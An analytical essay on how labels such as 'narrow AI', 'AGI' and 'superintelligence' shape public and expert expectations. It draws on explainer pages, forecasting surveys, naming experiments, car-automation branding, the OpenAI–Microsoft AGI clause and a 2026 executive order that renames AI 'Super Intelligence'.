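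The AI effect and the AGI Fallacy both begin with the belief that a task requires real intelligence. Before a machine does the task, this belief makes success seem far off. Afterward, people have to give up the belief or accept that the machine is intelligent, and most give up the belief. That can be reasonable, as when Deep Blue's success showed that excellent chess does not require general ability. François Chollet defends critics of AI on roughly these grounds. It becomes unreasonable when someone keeps changing the requirement so that no machine could ever meet it.

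Most of the evidence for the AI effect is anecdotal, and much of it comes from AI researchers who feel they deserve more credit. Marketing also counteracts the effect, because a company that sells software has an incentive to keep calling it AI after it works.

### Explainers that call every system narrow

The three-stage scheme assumes that nothing important lies between narrow and general AI, and many explainers still sort current systems on that assumption. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, an undated page whose banner advertises a 2026 report, describes narrow AI as "the only type of AI that exists today". It classes ChatGPT as narrow because it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat". This confuses the medium with the task, since a chatbot can do many tasks through text, just as a lawyer can by email.

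SlashGear also calls these systems narrow, but for a different reason. It notes that ChatGPT can't drive a car, Tesla's Autopilot can't compose music and AlphaFold can't hold a conversation. This was all true when the article appeared, but if lacking one skill makes a system narrow, then people who can't drive or compose music are narrow too.

IBM's page could also mislead readers about what to watch for. It describes "super AI" as having emotions, needs, beliefs and desires. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires none of these and leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A reader waiting for a machine with feelings might not notice one that did research better than any scientist. The page also states that today's generative tools cannot understand an essay or put it in context. Current models explain an essay's argument and background well enough for students to rely on them,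 though philosophers can dispute whether this counts as understanding.

Some explainers use the grid from *Levels of AGI*. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, called it the most useful way to think about the subject and told readers that the models behind ChatGPT were general but only "emerging", the grid's lowest level for AI. This is more informative than IBM's account, which puts ChatGPT in the same class as Deep Blue.

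The more precise description has dated faster, however. Salim took the 2023 ratings from Morris and colleagues and supported them with a paper by Apple researchers reporting that OpenAI's model o1 struggled with genuine mathematical reasoning. Two years later, Alpöge and Claude had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The grid can accommodate that because people can move the models to a higher level. But an old article keeps its original ratings, which are of little use unless the reader checks the date.

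These explainers show what people can read about AI, but not what they believe after reading it. Someone who has used a chatbot to plan a holiday, fix a spreadsheet and draft a complaint may ignore a page that describes the chatbot as narrow.

### How the question changes experts' forecasts

There is better evidence that wording affects AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed them several times about two future events. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is full automation of labor, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

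Jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job that way, so full automation of labor should become feasible no later than HLMI. Researchers put it much later in all three surveys:

| Year of survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
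| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The earliest of these surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, about a fifth of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted. The gap persisted in the much larger 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

Respondents to the question about jobs were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", which ruled out the most obvious reasons for a later date. But they had already been asked about four particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Picturing a surgeon at work may remind people of practical obstacles that they overlook when they read "every task". This explanation is a guess, though the size of the gap is well established.

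A journalist could therefore have accurately reported in 2024 that experts expected machines to surpass people in 2047, or that they expected human jobs to last into the next century. The gap between the two forecasts was several times larger than the HLMI forecast's 13-year shift since 2022, although the jobs forecast shifted by 48 years in the same period.

The abbreviation HLMI adds to the confusion because it has had several meanings. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, used it for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence. "Human-level" meant that machines could together do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. "High-level" had the stricter definition that Grace and colleagues used. Müller and Bostrom had used HLMI for a machine that could do most human jobs as well as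 a typical person. If machines did 95 percent of paid tasks better than the median worker and failed at the rest, HLMI would have arrived under the "human-level" definition and probably under Müller and Bostrom's, but not under the "high-level" one.

These forecasts are outdated because they predate the models of 2025 and 2026. They are still useful as evidence that wording affects answers, since the same field gave inconsistent answers to two questions about nearly the same event. The public is probably at least as sensitive to wording, but there is little good evidence of what ordinary people understand by "AGI". If a poll asks when AGI will arrive, one respondent may answer about a talking robot and another about mass unemployment.

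### Experiments on names and descriptions

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that described the same system in different words and compared people's reactions. Most of the participants lived in Britain.

In one study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated whatever it brought to mind. The choice of term accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar what they rated seemed, 18 percent in how capable, and 14 percent in how controllable. People considered artificial intelligence more humanlike than most of the other terms and harder to control than a computer program.

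Respondents also found "artificial intelligence" less familiar than "computer program" or "algorithm". This fits the AI effect, since people may reserve the term for technology that still seems new. But the researchers asked only once, so the result doesn't show that any technology lost the name as people got used to it.

The same participants then compared the system with a person on 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to their ratings. On a five-point scale, ratings for the alternative terms differed from those for "artificial intelligence" by at most 0.14 points, while ratings for the best and worst tasks differed by more than 1.8. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison hid the effect, because people comparing a machine with a human may treat every term as meaning "not a human".

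The other experiment had 622 participants and measured trust and fairness. Some read that a system assigned maintenance work to a factory employee, and others that it judged his performance from recordings of calls with customers. Participants trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and considered it fairer, although the rest of the text was identical. For assigning maintenance work, they trusted a "computer program" or a "robot" about as much as a human manager, but trusted "artificial intelligence" significantly less.

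A grander name can therefore lower trust, and its effect can vary by setting. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any machine label for judging Chris's calls and the worst for assigning his maintenance work.

Critics of AI companies worry more about humanlike language, such as "thinks" or "understands". Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* argues that such language oversells systems and draws attention away from the people responsible for them. It cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" before showing that it understands anything "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

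Fifty years later, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the worry in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used humanlike wording, such as how models "think", and half used neutral wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

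The humanlike wording had little or no effect on any of these views. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially, so the experiment could detect a change. The warnings also led people to describe AI in more humanlike terms. Hou and colleagues note that one reading session can't rule out a gradual effect from years of exposure to humanlike wording.

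The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the 2022 experiments knew almost nothing about the system except its name, so the name influenced them a lot. Participants in the 2026 experiment had several pages of explanation, and the content mattered far more than the wording. If this is right, an article arguing that AGI is fifty years away will affect readers mainly through its argument, and the label "narrow AI" will matter most to people who read only the headline.

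None of these experiments used the terms narrow AI, AGI or superintelligence, so they are indirect evidence about the three-stage scheme. Researchers could run a simple direct test by giving people the same description of a chatbot, labelled "narrow AI", "emerging AGI" or "general-purpose AI", and asking what they expect the chatbot to do in five years.

### Levels and names in cars

Morris and colleagues modeled Levels of AGI on the six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, published by SAE International, an association of engineers. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 4, the car drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions, and nobody needs to watch. The system Tesla sold as Autopilot was Level 2.

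Drivers usually see a product's name rather than its category, and the name can suggest something different. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organization funded by American insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems. The survey gave only the systems' names, without the makers' names or any description. Forty-eight percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", and 6 percent thought it would be safe to take a nap. At most a third thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with any of the other systems.

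Of the five systems, only Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Yet Autopilot's name gave people more confidence in it than hands-free driving gave them in Super Cruise.

Experience with a system changes people's expectations, but doesn't always make them more accurate. In a 2022 survey by the same institute, 53 percent of regular users of Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Among owners, what the system let them do and how the company advertised it probably mattered more than the name.

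Neither survey tested the SAE levels, and drivers might have answered more cautiously if someone had explained Level 2 to them. But the surveys show that a careful technical scale doesn't help people who never see it. Levels of AGI would have the same problem if companies mentioned its ratings only when they were flattering. Its lowest general level is called "Emerging AGI", so a company could also advertise a kind of AGI without making a false statement.

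A driver can learn from a car's SAE level whether they have to watch the road. Levels of AGI rates performance against skilled adults, but an office worker can't learn from a 90th-percentile rating whether to check a model's figures before sending them to a client. The separate autonomy scale that Morris and colleagues proposed comes closer to providing that guidance.

### Forecasts from people with an interest

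Many of the best-known statements about AGI and superintelligence come from people who are raising money to build them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. By then, Salim reports, his co-founder Ilya Sutskever had left OpenAI and raised a billion dollars for a company devoted to building it safely. According to SlashGear, Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank invests heavily in AI, told shareholders that superintelligence could have 10,000 times human brainpower by 2035.

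Having a motive for a forecast doesn't make it false, and Altman's can't be proven wrong until around the end of 2032, 3,000 days after late 2024. Son's is harder to assess because no accepted scale defines "10,000 times" human intelligence, so nobody could check in 2035 whether he had been right.

People who warn about AI use similar language. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written about how hard it would be to control a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who promote AI and those who warn that it could destroy humanity support the same picture of a machine with supreme abilities. That is a fair description of the rhetoric, but whether the picture is accurate depends on what the systems turn out to do.

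The best-known defense of the claim that AGI has already arrived is a February 2026 article in *Nature* by academics. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) dismissed the claim as true only "if we squint".

Declaring AGI once had direct financial consequences for OpenAI. Under the terms it agreed with Microsoft in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

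OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. When either company said how close AGI was, the public had reason to wonder which definition would benefit that company. The panel only partly solved this problem, because the announcement contained no definition for the panel to apply.

The companies dropped most of this six months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it as the end of the AGI clause. The companies thus replaced a disputed category with a date and a cap, which are much easier to verify.

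### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the White House's reasoning that today's systems do far more than people imagined when the older term came into use. Trump has called the new term "much more accurate" and people who keep using the old one "the enemy".

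The order applies the new name to everything that already counted as AI under federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. Film recommendation software and AlphaFold 2 fit this description, and Deep Blue probably does too. Bostrom's term applied only to systems far better than people at nearly everything, whereas the official one requires neither breadth nor any particular level of performance.

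Under the order, ordinary programs gain a name that researchers had reserved for machines that don't exist yet. This reverses the AI effect, in which people stop calling a chess program "AI" because it has become ordinary.

The US government's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" may not be final. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them. Wiley also warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules.

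So far, both vocabularies are in use. Giella found a State Department page that calls a program the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed from one office had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or come close.

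Nobody seems to have measured whether the new name changes what the public expects. Experiments by Langer and colleagues suggest that it could make ordinary software seem more capable to people who know nothing else about it, without making them trust it more. The name has already made some political statements ambiguous. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He evidently meant machines that surpass people, but as the executive branch uses the word, the ban would also cover spam filters.
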